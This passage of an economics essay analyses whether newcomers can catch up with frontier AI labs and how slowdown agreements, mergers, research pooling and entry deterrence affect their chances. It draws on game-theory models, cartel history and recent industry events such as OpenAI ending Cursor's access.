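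Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today. A year from now, matching it would cost about $333 million at the low estimate and $17 million at the high one. If the leader's training spending grows fourfold over that year, as Anthropic's total computing bill has been growing, its next model will cost $4 billion. A follower could then stay one year behind on a twelfth of the leader's training budget, even at the low estimate. The leader also benefits from the better algorithms, but it uses the savings to train a more capable model.

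A follower can also avoid the leader's dead ends by learning from papers and rumors, and knowing that something is possible helps it decide what to work on. Final runs were about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, so a developer that could skip all the exploration would save about 90% of that computing. Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. If followers need fewer experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research computing. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax but only 12.3% at Z.ai, close to OpenAI's 9.6%. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are excluded. The estimates have wide margins of error, and Denain and Wu considered the evidence inconclusive.

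These savings only help a developer reach a level that the leader has already passed. A developer that wants to overtake the leader has to pay for its own exploration. The economics therefore favor a crowded second tier and a small group at the front, as Vipra and Korinek (2023) predicted in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They argued that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, because a model is very expensive to develop and cheap to run for each additional customer, but they expected intense competition behind the frontier. They were replying to a leaked memo in which a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any real protection from competitors. The memo's claim has proved fairly accurate for models a year or so old. No monopoly has appeared at the frontier, where Anthropic, a minor player beside OpenAI in 2023, now competes with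 it for first place.

Even if imitation is cheap, entry may not be profitable, because prices fall as well. Anthropic says a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, partly because of a lower price. Contract discounts and lower prices on new models reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. By the time an entrant can match last year's best model, customers are paying less for that level of ability.

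### Who has tried since 2023

The table lists developers that started after 2022 or were still trying to reach the frontier after that year. Amounts and descriptions of private companies' ownership are as of the date beside them.

| Developer | Started | Money | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | $20 billion in one round (January 2026) | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer | Private (2025) |
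| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Over $1 billion in one round (February 2024) | Private, with Alibaba as a major investor (2024) |
| Mistral AI | 2023 | €1.7 billion in one round (September 2025) | Private, with the chip-equipment maker ASML as largest shareholder (2025) |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | About $3 billion in total (April 2025) | Private (2025) |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | $2 billion in one round (October 2025) | Private (2025) |
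| Thinking Machines | 2025 | $2 billion in one round (July 2025) | Private (2025) |
| Xiaomi | 2025 (first MiMo model) | The parent company's other businesses | Division of a listed phone maker |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 2019 | Spent $216 million on research computing (year to June 2025) | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Spent $141 million on research computing (year to September 2025) | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
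| Inflection AI | 2022 | $1.3 billion in one round (June 2023) | Lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 |

None of them leads on capability. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The best open-weight models, several of them from the Chinese developers in the table, remain some months behind.

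xAI came closest in computing power. Epoch counted it among the five leading labs in late 2025, though probably in fifth place. It got there in under three years with the backing of one of the richest people in the world, and then became part of a much larger company. SpaceX valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion, according to AI Central, in *Access Revoked*. The merger did not reduce the number of frontier developers, because SpaceX had no such lab of its own, but it did end xAI's time as an independent company.

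The other sums are small by the standards of 2026. Anthropic spent about $1 billion a month on training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, so $2 billion would cover two months at that rate. A start-up with that much money has to find a cheaper method, raise far more or settle for a place behind the frontier. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent less than a twentieth of OpenAI's 2024 total on research computing. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Anthropic itself entered when competing required much less money. All its computing in 2023 cost less than half a billion dollars.

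The incumbents' cooperation on safety did not shut down entry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in July 2023, and investors put billions of dollars into new developers afterwards. Nobody can tell from this record whether the cooperation discouraged some founders or encouraged others. Investment in AI was booming in the same years, which could have hidden a deterrent effect, and founders who decided against starting a company are not recorded. The cooperation was also mild, mostly shared information and voluntary standards. The incumbents have publicly supported a slower pace only since September 2026, too recently for a new company to have built a frontier model in response.

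A better test would need an agreement that surprised investors. Researchers could then compare funding just before and just after the agreement, both for developers it covered and for similar developers it did not. Chinese developers would make a poor comparison group because their shortage of chips also affects entry.

### OpenAI and Cursor

An incumbent can also try to exclude a competitor without any agreement. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion, and the purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had acknowledged in court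 that xAI used OpenAI's models to generate training data, and called this standard industry practice.

Both companies are incumbents, and Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so it is hard to separate the stated reason from rivalry. Cursor had little to lose, because its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic, and developers could still use them through their own accounts or cloud services, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. When incumbents compete, one company's refusal to supply a customer also gives another an opportunity. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

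Anthropic has also cut off customers. In June 2025 it restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company, and two months later it revoked OpenAI's access. A small developer has more to fear from such decisions than SpaceX does, particularly if its product depends on a single supplier. The threat of exclusion can also turn customers into competitors, because some will respond by building their own models. Cursor had been training one with SpaceXAI for several months before OpenAI gave notice, Fortune (2026) reported when the sale was agreed.

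## Agreements to slow down

A joint slowdown gives outsiders time to catch up. In the running example, the entrant starts 12 months behind. If all three incumbents delay their arrival by 12 months while the entrant keeps working at full speed, it is no longer behind, and its chance of winning rises from 11.9% to 25%. Its expected gain after the entry cost rises from $1.9 billion to $15 billion.

The slowdown also makes entry worthwhile for developers that are further behind, raising the maximum lag from about 14.6 months to 26.6 months. Among developers 12 months behind, six could now enter and each still expect a profit, up from two.

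The effect is smaller if some incumbents don't take part:

| Incumbents that delay 12 months | Chance of each that delays | Chance of each that does not | Entrant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.4% | 11.9% |
| One | 14.5% | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Two | 18.3% | 45.1% | 18.3% |
| All three | 25% | – | 25% |

When two incumbents slow down, the third gains far more than the entrant does. If all three have agreed to slow down, a member that breaks the agreement raises its chance from 25% to 45%, a gain worth $20 billion. So the most immediate threat to a partial slowdown comes from a company already at the frontier.

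These figures assume that the entrant's progress does not depend on the incumbents' progress. This is reasonable while the entrant is repeating the incumbents' work, but not once it has caught up.

### When two firms can agree to wait

Whether labs would slow down depends partly on how dangerous they think it is to continue. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-maximizing firms would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. Drew Fudenberg also co-wrote the 1983 paper on patent races, but those races carried no risk of disaster.

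Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is its accumulated progress, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) rises or stays the same as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

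Until then, firm *i* earns exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ) per unit of time, where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but *α* is greater than *β*, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Research has no direct cost.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed *g*, stay safe, and see their profits grow at rate *g*(*α* − *β*). If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate *α* − *β*, but they face the hazard. When the hazard has a constant value *λ* above the threshold, pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

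*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

A second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. That is a bigger sacrifice than in a joint slowdown, where the rival's restraint gives some of the growth back. The leader gains from slowing, at least briefly, only if *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

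- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

For hazards that rise with distance, Fudenberg and Koh substitute the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises *g* to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, as do a higher hazard and more patient firms.

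In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard equivalent to 0.9, in which the leader is at the threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the leader should wait for it. If the rival will keep racing, waiting is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit and racing 0.3448, so the leader races. The firms can sustain pacing by threatening that both will race forever if either stops pacing.

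### Why the leader lets its rival catch up

In the pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. The leader may first race further ahead, but then it stops and waits. Once level, the firms advance together along the safety threshold. If they are moderately above it, they pause until it reaches them. The follower has a reason to hurry because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never stops, because by waiting it would lose too much growth and remain exposed to the danger its existing models already create.

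An entrant in the follower's position would do well, because it would end up level with the incumbents, which in the running example means a 25% chance. Catching up adds no danger in the model, because the hazard depends only on the most capable firm. The danger would increase if the entrant then passed the incumbents, or if they sped up to stay ahead.

The model has no entrants, though, since both firms are present from the start and neither pays an entry cost. A third firm could make pacing less attractive to the other two. With the numbers above, pacing from a level start is worth 0.4 to each firm and racing about 0.345. If pacing attracted an entrant that racing would have kept out, and the entrant took more than about 14% of the incumbents' profits from the beginning, the incumbents would do better to race. In the running example, a fourth developer level with the other three takes a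 quarter of each incumbent's expected prize. A later loss would count for less, but this extension suggests that the prospect of entry could prevent an agreement that two firms would otherwise keep.

A newcomer that has caught up with the established labs also faces the risk of disaster, and if that risk is high, it has the same reason to slow down as they do. If the risk is low, the newcomer may prefer to overtake them, but then the established labs would have had trouble slowing down even without it.

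Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress. A new model stays secret for a time *L* until its developer deploys it, so a firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is short. With the same numbers, their formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 units of time for a constant hazard of 0.9, and only 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives however long the lag is.

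They suggest that evaluators working inside the labs, as in Amodei's first step, could reveal progress before deployment. These evaluators would not reveal the progress of a developer outside the agreement. A start-up that has released nothing is especially hard to monitor, because the incumbents may not learn how advanced its work is until it releases its first model.

### When only one lab slows down

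Anthropic delayed its main training run unilaterally, and Gan calculated how much such restraint can achieve. When Gan's three labs race, they devote 50% of their computing power to capability research. If all three had to adopt the same share, the one that maximized their combined profit would be 0.06%. That is close to a halt, and far more drastic than anything Anthropic has done.

If one lab alone adopts the coordinated share, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if a common rule bound all three labs to that share. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. Milder restraint achieves a similar fraction. If one lab cuts its research to 10% of its computing, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule at that level.

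By Gan's formula, the rivals arrive after about 20 months instead of 18, while the restrained lab takes 69. If an entrant arrives after 30 months and doesn't respond to the others, its chance of winning is about 19%. This is close to its chance when two incumbents delay by a year, because the restrained lab has almost dropped out of the contest.

When one lab slows down, its rivals do not always do the same. Each rival is now more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, but extra speed also raises its chance of winning by more than before. For small changes in a level race, rivals slow down only if the prize exceeds *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, where *N* is the number of labs and *B* is what a lab keeps if it does not win. The prize must be more than three times *B* with three labs and more than eight times *B* with four. So if a new developer enters and the labs are not already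 at full speed, restraint by one of them is more likely to make the others speed up.

Gan also finds that a voluntary promise by all three labs to adopt the coordinated share would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again. This finding is less favorable to agreements than Fudenberg and Koh's result, mainly because the labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period and cannot respond when another lab breaks its promise. Real labs can respond to a broken promise, but only if they can detect it.

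### What ended price cartels

Economists have much more evidence on agreements to restrict sales than on agreements to restrict research. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of private companies that fixed prices or divided markets. These cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and some survived for decades.

The review covers about fifty cartels in 19 industries that researchers had studied in detail. Entry was the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of these cartels. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter, and cheating ended only three cartels. Entry generally plays a smaller role in larger samples. Among 71 international cartels from between the world wars, entry ended about 16%, while cheating and disagreement ended 24%. In another sample, of 54 cartels, new entry or customers' use of substitutes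 contributed to a third of the failures.

None of these samples is random. Many of the cartels are known only because prosecutors found them, and researchers tend to choose industries with good records or eventful histories. The case studies may also undercount entry. If a cartel invited a newcomer to join and then could not agree on the newcomer's quota, Levenstein and Suslow recorded the breakdown as a bargaining problem rather than as entry.

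Entry became more likely as a cartel aged, because outsiders had more time to respond to its high prices. American salt producers tried repeatedly to fix prices in the nineteenth century, but each attempt collapsed within a year or two because new producers could enter too easily. Shipping cartels were better at keeping rivals out. One study in the review, which covers 47 attempts to enter their routes, found that the cartels let some newcomers in peacefully and fought others with price wars, which typically lasted three months and halved prices to the ports the newcomer served. Other cartels got governments to help keep rivals out through regulations, export tariffs or antidumping duties.

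A later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), covers 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990 and estimates how each cartel's features affected its yearly risk of breaking up. It groups entry with defection and disagreement as "natural death", so it provides little evidence about entry alone. A third of the cartels compensated members whose sales differed from their agreed allocation, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. This suggests that a slowdown that depends on the threat of renewed racing could be fragile, although retaliation may instead be a sign that a cartel is already failing.

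In a research slowdown, as in a price cartel, members give up something individually profitable while outsiders remain free to take advantage. Anyone with a saltworks can profit immediately when a cartel raises the price of salt, but a newcomer that gains time from an AI slowdown still has to spend billions of dollars before it has a frontier model to sell. The slowdowns that labs have announced or discussed are also much shorter than a typical cartel.

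In other ways, labs that agree to slow down are more exposed to new rivals than price cartels are. A shipping cartel can cut its prices within days of a rival's arrival, but a lab that has given up six months of research can't get that time back. Levenstein and Suslow also cite an argument that cartel members tend to neglect innovations, which gives newcomers an opening. That argument would apply even more to a research slowdown, since its members neglect innovation deliberately.

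Price cartels also lack the shared danger that gives AI labs a reason to keep their agreement. A salt producer that cheats takes sales from the others at little risk to itself, while a lab that speeds up endangers itself as well as others. The cartel record is good evidence that outsiders enter when entry is cheap and restraint lasts for years, but weak evidence that a pause of a few months would bring in a new frontier developer.

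### How incumbents could slow down and keep their lead

One way to stop outsiders from catching up is to apply the slowdown to them too. If a law delayed every developer's arrival by 12 months, the entrant's chance would stay at 11.9%. But laws don't impose delays directly, and the type of limit makes a large difference. Under a fixed ceiling on training compute, the incumbents stop when they reach it while the entrant keeps going, so everyone ends up level if the ceiling stays in place long enough.

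A limit on the rate of progress would have the opposite effect. Suppose the incumbents are 18 months from arrival and the entrant is 30 months away. A rule that halves everyone's speed would extend those times to 36 and 60 months, so the gap would double from 12 to 24 months and the entrant's chance would fall to 5.2%. This assumes that the lead in months decides the contest. If customers care about the difference in capability instead, the rule doesn't widen the lead.

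Either limit works only on the developers it covers. A US law would not bind a Chinese lab, and rules like Amodei's would start only near the frontier, so a new developer could move as fast as it liked until it got close.

Incumbents can also make their restraint conditional. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) describes Anthropic's statement that it expected to slow or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. The labs would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

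Such a condition protects a lab from its closest rivals, but a developer a year behind may not count as near the frontier. If the incumbents resumed work once the entrant was within six months of them, the entrant's chance would rise from 11.9% to 17.5%, compared with 25% if it caught up completely.

The entrant also has to believe that the incumbents would resume racing. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that this is plausible at intermediate levels of danger, where it is an equilibrium for rivals to race each other. Above the upper cutoff, racing is no longer an equilibrium, so the threat is least believable when the danger is greatest. At that level of danger, a newcomer that caught up would also have a strong reason to slow down.

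Developers could also agree to pause based on what their models can do. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they have brought the danger below agreed safety thresholds. A follower in the scheme could catch up to the point where the leaders stopped, but would have to stop there too. The scheme would not restrain developers outside it, and a formal version could break antitrust law.

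Outsiders have less to gain from short pauses. Anthropic's six-week delay raises the entrant's chance from 11.9% to about 12.3%, and the same delay by all three incumbents would raise it to about 13.1%. A company starting from nothing could hardly take advantage of either because of the long wait for chips. Developers that already have chips and staff benefit most.

A pause may also delay the incumbents by less time than it lasts. In Gan's model, the labs' computing power doubles every six months, even while they hold back research. A lab that stops capability research for the first 12 months resumes with four times as much computing power and, by Gan's formula, arrives only about 5.2 months late. If all three incumbents did this, the entrant's chance would rise to 16.7% instead of 25%. But they would have to keep buying chips during the pause, and investors may be reluctant to pay for them.

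Keeping a slowdown short also limits how much it improves safety. If Gan's three labs adopt the best common rule that delays them by no more than 12 months, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%. Without that limit, the probability falls to 6%, but the labs take 51 months longer to arrive.

Some developers are too far behind for any likely slowdown to help them. A developer three years behind would still be two years behind after a 12-month joint delay, with a 5.2% chance of winning. The incumbents would have to delay by more than 21 months to make its entry worthwhile. This does little to reassure labs worried about their nearest rivals, because the best open-weight developers are only months behind and an incumbent that refuses to join is not behind at all.

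## Pooling research, merging and sharing technology

Incumbents can also cooperate to become stronger, by exchanging research results, merging two projects, or helping a rival that agrees to stop competing. In the running example, a simple merger makes entry more attractive, even though each of these steps might seem to make it harder for a newcomer to reach the frontier.

### When two incumbents merge

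If two of the three level incumbents combine their projects and the combined project arrives no earlier than either would have alone, the entrant faces two rivals instead of three, and its chance of winning rises from 11.9% to 16.9%. The merged project would have to arrive about 9 months sooner to bring that chance back to 11.9%, and about 13 months sooner to make entry unprofitable.

Without a gain in speed, the merging labs lose as well. With the entrant in the race, their combined chance of winning falls from 58.7% before the merger to 41.6% after it, which reduces their expected winnings by about $17 billion. The third incumbent's chance rises from 29.4% to 41.6%, though it has done nothing. The merging labs recover their loss if the merger speeds them up by about 9 months, which is exactly the gain that cancels the entrant's advantage. So two labs that merge only to improve their odds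 won't make entry easier if they judge the speed gain correctly. Labs that merge to save money might, because a merger that saves them more than $17 billion is worthwhile even without a gain in speed.

Mergers in ordinary product markets can backfire in a similar way. *Losses from Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1980) models identical firms that each decide how much to produce, with constant unit costs and linear demand. A merged firm produces less than its parts did, to keep the price up, and its rivals respond by producing more. If three such firms earn $9 million each and two of them merge, the merged firm earns $16 million, less than the $18 million the two earned separately, while the third firm's profit rises to $16 million. In this model, a merger that includes less than 80% of the firms always reduces the merging firms' combined profit. The journal version, *Losses From Horizontal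 Merger* (1983), became a standard reference on mergers.

Salant and colleagues' merged firm loses because outsiders expand, whereas the merged labs lose because they have given up one of their two attempts at the prize. A merged company could keep both attempts by running two independent teams. The entrant would then gain nothing, but the company would save little. In *Merger in Contests*, Huck, Konrad and Müller (2000) likewise found that whether such a merger is profitable depends on how the contest works afterwards, how many contestants there are and how strongly it rewards being ahead. The last factor matters a great deal here. At a contest sensitivity of 0.096 per month, the merged project needs a gain of about 7 months to offset the loss of a rival, but at 0.01 it needs almost 6 years.

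Two labs could not gain nine months just by combining their chips. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, a project with twice the chips reaches the same point less than six months sooner, if progress depends only on the total computing it has used. To gain nine months, the labs would also need complementary knowledge, such as one team's training method and the other's data, and they would have to avoid losing months to reorganization.

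A merger that produces large cost savings can push out rivals already in the market. Ramos and Wollmann (2024), in *How Merger Synergies Can Harm Consumers*, modeled firms that decide whether to stay in the market after two competitors merge and cut their costs. If the weakest rival was only breaking even, savings large enough to benefit consumers if every firm stayed will drive that rival out, which can leave consumers worse off. New entry can reverse this harm only in a narrow range of cases, because a newcomer efficient enough to do so would usually have entered before the merger.

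*Mergers, Entry, and Consumer Welfare* (Caradonna, Miller and Sheu, 2021) shows that, under common assumptions about demand, entry that fully restores what consumers lost from a merger also makes the merger unprofitable. Firms that go ahead with a merger whose main benefit is higher prices therefore presumably don't expect much entry. This inference is weaker for AI labs, which might merge to work faster or to share the cost of chips.

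Allowing mergers can also encourage entry, because a founder who fails to win may still sell the company. In the example, a developer 18 months behind would enter after all if it expected to recover a little over $2 billion, on average, by selling itself to an incumbent. A rule that stopped incumbents from buying newcomers would remove that incentive.

### Sharing research without merging

When two labs exchange results but continue to compete, both are still trying to win the prize. The same gain in the labs' speed therefore harms the entrant much more than it would if they had merged.

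| Months two incumbents gain | Entrant's chance if they merge | Entrant's chance if they share research and stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.9% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 11.5% | 7.2% |
| 15 | 9.1% | 5.4% |

If labs share technology, a gain of 3.8 months is enough to make entry unprofitable, compared with 13 months if they merge. If all three incumbents share, 2.6 months is enough. These figures treat the cooperating labs' chances of success as independent. They overstate the deterrent if the labs come to rely on the same ideas, because a mistake in the shared research would then set them all back.

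Leaks also weaken it. Suppose two incumbents gain five months by sharing, and the entrant learns enough from departing staff and published work to arrive earlier too. If it gains about 0.9 months, entry becomes profitable again. (Publishing results to everyone is a different policy with its own effects on entry.)

Labs that share results may also decide to do less research. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin model two firms that sell the same product and do research to lower its cost. Each unit of research lowers a firm's own unit cost by 1 and its rival's by *β*, which measures how much knowledge spills over. When the firms set their research budgets separately, each ignores how its research helps its rival by lowering the rival's costs and hurts it by taking sales. When they set budgets jointly, they count both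 effects, so they do more research than they would separately if *β* is above one half and less if it is below.

Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, treated sharing results and setting budgets jointly as separate decisions, which gives four possible arrangements. The next table shows the results for each in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. The product's price starts at 100 above the firms' original unit cost and falls by 1 for each unit sold, and *x* units of research cost 2*x*². *β* is 1 with full sharing and 0 with none. The last column shows what a third firm would earn, before subtracting its entry cost, if it entered at the original unit cost and the other two did not change their research.

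| Arrangement | Research by each firm | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, no sharing | 12.5 | 12.5 | 352 |
| Joint budgets, no sharing | 5.9 | 5.9 | 487 |
| Separate budgets, full sharing | 6.3 | 12.5 | 352 |
| Joint budgets, full sharing | 14.3 | 28.6 | 115 |

Sharing research results alone does not change the entrant's profit. Each firm does half as much research because it gets the other's results for free, so their costs end up the same as without sharing. In Kamien, Muller and Zang's own version, which treats spillovers differently, firms that only share results make less progress than they would working independently. The entrant's profit falls sharply only when the firms also set their research budgets jointly. Setting budgets jointly without sharing results helps the entrant, because the firms coordinate to cut research, much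 as labs do in a slowdown.

Sharing safety findings is therefore unlikely to deter new developers by itself, and may even save them money if the findings reach them. A joint research program with a shared budget for chips would be a much greater obstacle, but no frontier labs have announced one.

Labs would also find it hard to start pooling research. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, modeled firms that privately make intermediate breakthroughs and must choose whether to disclose them. In their model, very large rewards for winning can discourage disclosure. Labs that believe the winner will take a $100 billion prize have strong reasons to withhold the results their partners most want.

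### What pooling did in other industries

In 1987 fourteen US chipmakers formed SEMATECH, a research consortium that received about $100 million a year from the federal government. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. They thought the most likely reason was that members had stopped duplicating one another's work.

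If so, the consortium made research cheaper but not necessarily faster, and an entrant in an AI race loses little when its rivals only save money. Frontier labs might behave differently from chipmakers because the labs are short of chips. A lab that no longer had to repeat a partner's experiments could immediately use the freed computing power for new ones.

Patent pools provide older evidence. In 1856 the leading American sewing-machine makers combined their patents in the country's first patent pool, which lasted until 1877. Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, compared invention before, during and after the pool. Patenting fell while the pool existed, especially among its members. Because patent counts can mislead, they also tracked how many stitches a minute the machines could sew, which improved more slowly too. In later work on pools in 20 US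 industries in the 1930s, they found that patenting declined most where a pool had combined competing firms' patents on substitute technologies.

Sewing-machine makers outside the pool had to license its patents or risk a lawsuit, so the pool could obstruct them even while its members innovated less. AI labs can't obstruct newcomers this way, because they protect their methods mostly through secrecy, and a newcomer can train a large model without a license from OpenAI or Google. If members of an AI research pool also innovated less, outsiders would catch up.

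There is less historical evidence on how pooling affects entry than on how it affects research. The argument for deterrence depends on pooling making incumbents much faster, and the evidence gives a reason to doubt that it does.

### Who pays to keep a newcomer out

Incumbents may also spend money to keep new developers out, for example by lobbying for a costly licensing requirement. When one succeeds, the rest also benefit, so each has a reason to let the others pay. An agreement among them could end this free riding.

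Established firms don't always free ride on each other's efforts to deter entry. Gilbert and Vives (1986), in *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, found that firms acting separately don't do too little to deter entry, and may deter it even when all of them would earn more by allowing it. In their model, the incumbents keep a newcomer out by producing so much that no profitable market is left for it. An incumbent that leaves this production to the others also gives up the sales, so each wants to produce a large share. Every firm in the model also knows how much total output is enough to keep the newcomer out.

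In *Noncooperative Entry Deterrence, Uncertainty, and the Free Rider Problem* (1987), Michael Waldman dropped the assumption that firms know how much effort will deter entry. Each additional dollar then only makes entry somewhat less likely, and the firm that spends it gets only part of the benefit. For some kinds of effort, the firms therefore spend less than would be best for them as a group.

*Entry Deterrence, Concentration, and Merger Policy* (Das Varma and De Stefano, 2022) builds on Waldman's version. Incumbents spend a total of *X*, which raises the newcomer's entry cost by *D*(*X*)·*u*, where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. The newcomer sees the added cost and enters if it still expects a profit. If it would have gained *G* without the added cost, the probability of entry is *G*/*D*(*X*), capped at 1. An incumbent that would lose *L* from entry keeps spending until another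 dollar reduces its own expected loss by only a dollar. Incumbents acting together count everyone's losses, so they spend more.

In the running example, each incumbent loses about $4 billion of its expected prize if the entrant comes in, and the entrant gains $1.9 billion. Suppose *D*(*X*) equals *X*, so that each dollar spent on obstruction costs the entrant 50 cents on average. If the three incumbents act separately and contribute equally, they spend $2.8 billion in total, and the entrant comes in with a probability of 70%. If they act together, they spend $4.8 billion and reduce that probability to 40%. Incumbents acting separately may also spend nothing, because none of them would pay the whole amount alone.

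In Das Varma and De Stefano's model, when incumbents have different amounts at stake, only the one with the most to lose pays to deter entry. A merger can create a firm with more to lose than any existing incumbent. They give the example of Comcast and Time Warner Cable, two cable companies that proposed to merge in 2014. The companies mostly served different areas, so they barely competed for subscribers. But both wanted to defeat rules that would have stopped them from slowing down streaming services such as Netflix, and a merged company would have had a stronger reason to pay for that effort. The companies abandoned the merger after regulators objected.

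A merger between competitors also makes the market more profitable to enter, and Das Varma and De Stefano show that either effect can be larger. In the running example, the increase in profitability is larger. If two incumbents merge without gaining speed, the entrant's expected gain rises from $1.9 billion to $6.9 billion. Obstruction at the same price would then cost the two remaining incumbents more than the $17 billion they stand to lose from entry, so they would do better to let the entrant in.

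Most barriers to entry in frontier AI resemble Gilbert and Vives' case. A lab that leases chips years ahead or hires scarce researchers makes entry harder for newcomers, but it does so mainly for its own benefit and would continue without an agreement. Lobbying for rules is closer to Waldman's case, so cooperation is more likely to change how much labs lobby.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

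A leader can also pay a follower to stay out, or share technology with it on that condition. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a technology-sharing deal between two rivals, which they present as great powers. The follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and inspects them to check that they aren't building weapons.

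Paying an entrant to stay out can fail because the entrant falls further behind while it waits. In the running example, entry would cost the incumbents $11.9 billion in total and earn the entrant only $1.9 billion, so a payment of $5 billion would leave both sides better off. But if the incumbents promise to pay in installments over several years, then after 2.6 months of waiting the entrant is more than 14.6 months behind and could no longer enter at a profit, so the incumbents have no reason to keep paying. An entrant that foresees this will refuse the deal. If the incumbents pay in advance instead, the entrant could take the money and enter anyway.

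Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to race again if the leader breaks the agreement. Both sides always have something to lose, so the agreement can hold without a court to enforce it. Stafford and Trager also found that such agreements can survive when neither side can perfectly monitor the other.

When the rewards for coming first are high, the rivals in the model can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate. A follower close behind prefers to try to win. If the gap is wide, the leader has little fear of being overtaken and keeps its discoveries to itself, while the follower may keep racing for the useful results it gets along the way.

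The running example gives a similar result. Suppose the technology the incumbents would share is worth $5 billion to the entrant. If the entrant is less than about 8.5 months behind, it expects to gain more than that by entering, so it refuses the deal. If it is more than 14.6 months behind, it would stay out anyway, so the incumbents would gain nothing by sharing. A bargain is possible only between those two points. The upper limit has a different cause than in Stafford and Trager's model, because in the example an entrant that doesn't win earns nothing.

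Unlike states, companies can sign enforceable contracts. That would make the payment scheme workable, but antitrust law makes it very risky to pay a competitor to stay out. There are also more possible followers. Few countries could race for the most advanced AI, but any well-funded group of researchers can start a company. If incumbents rewarded one of them for holding back, others might start companies hoping for a similar reward. A start-up's promise also binds only the start-up, so its researchers could leave and found another one.

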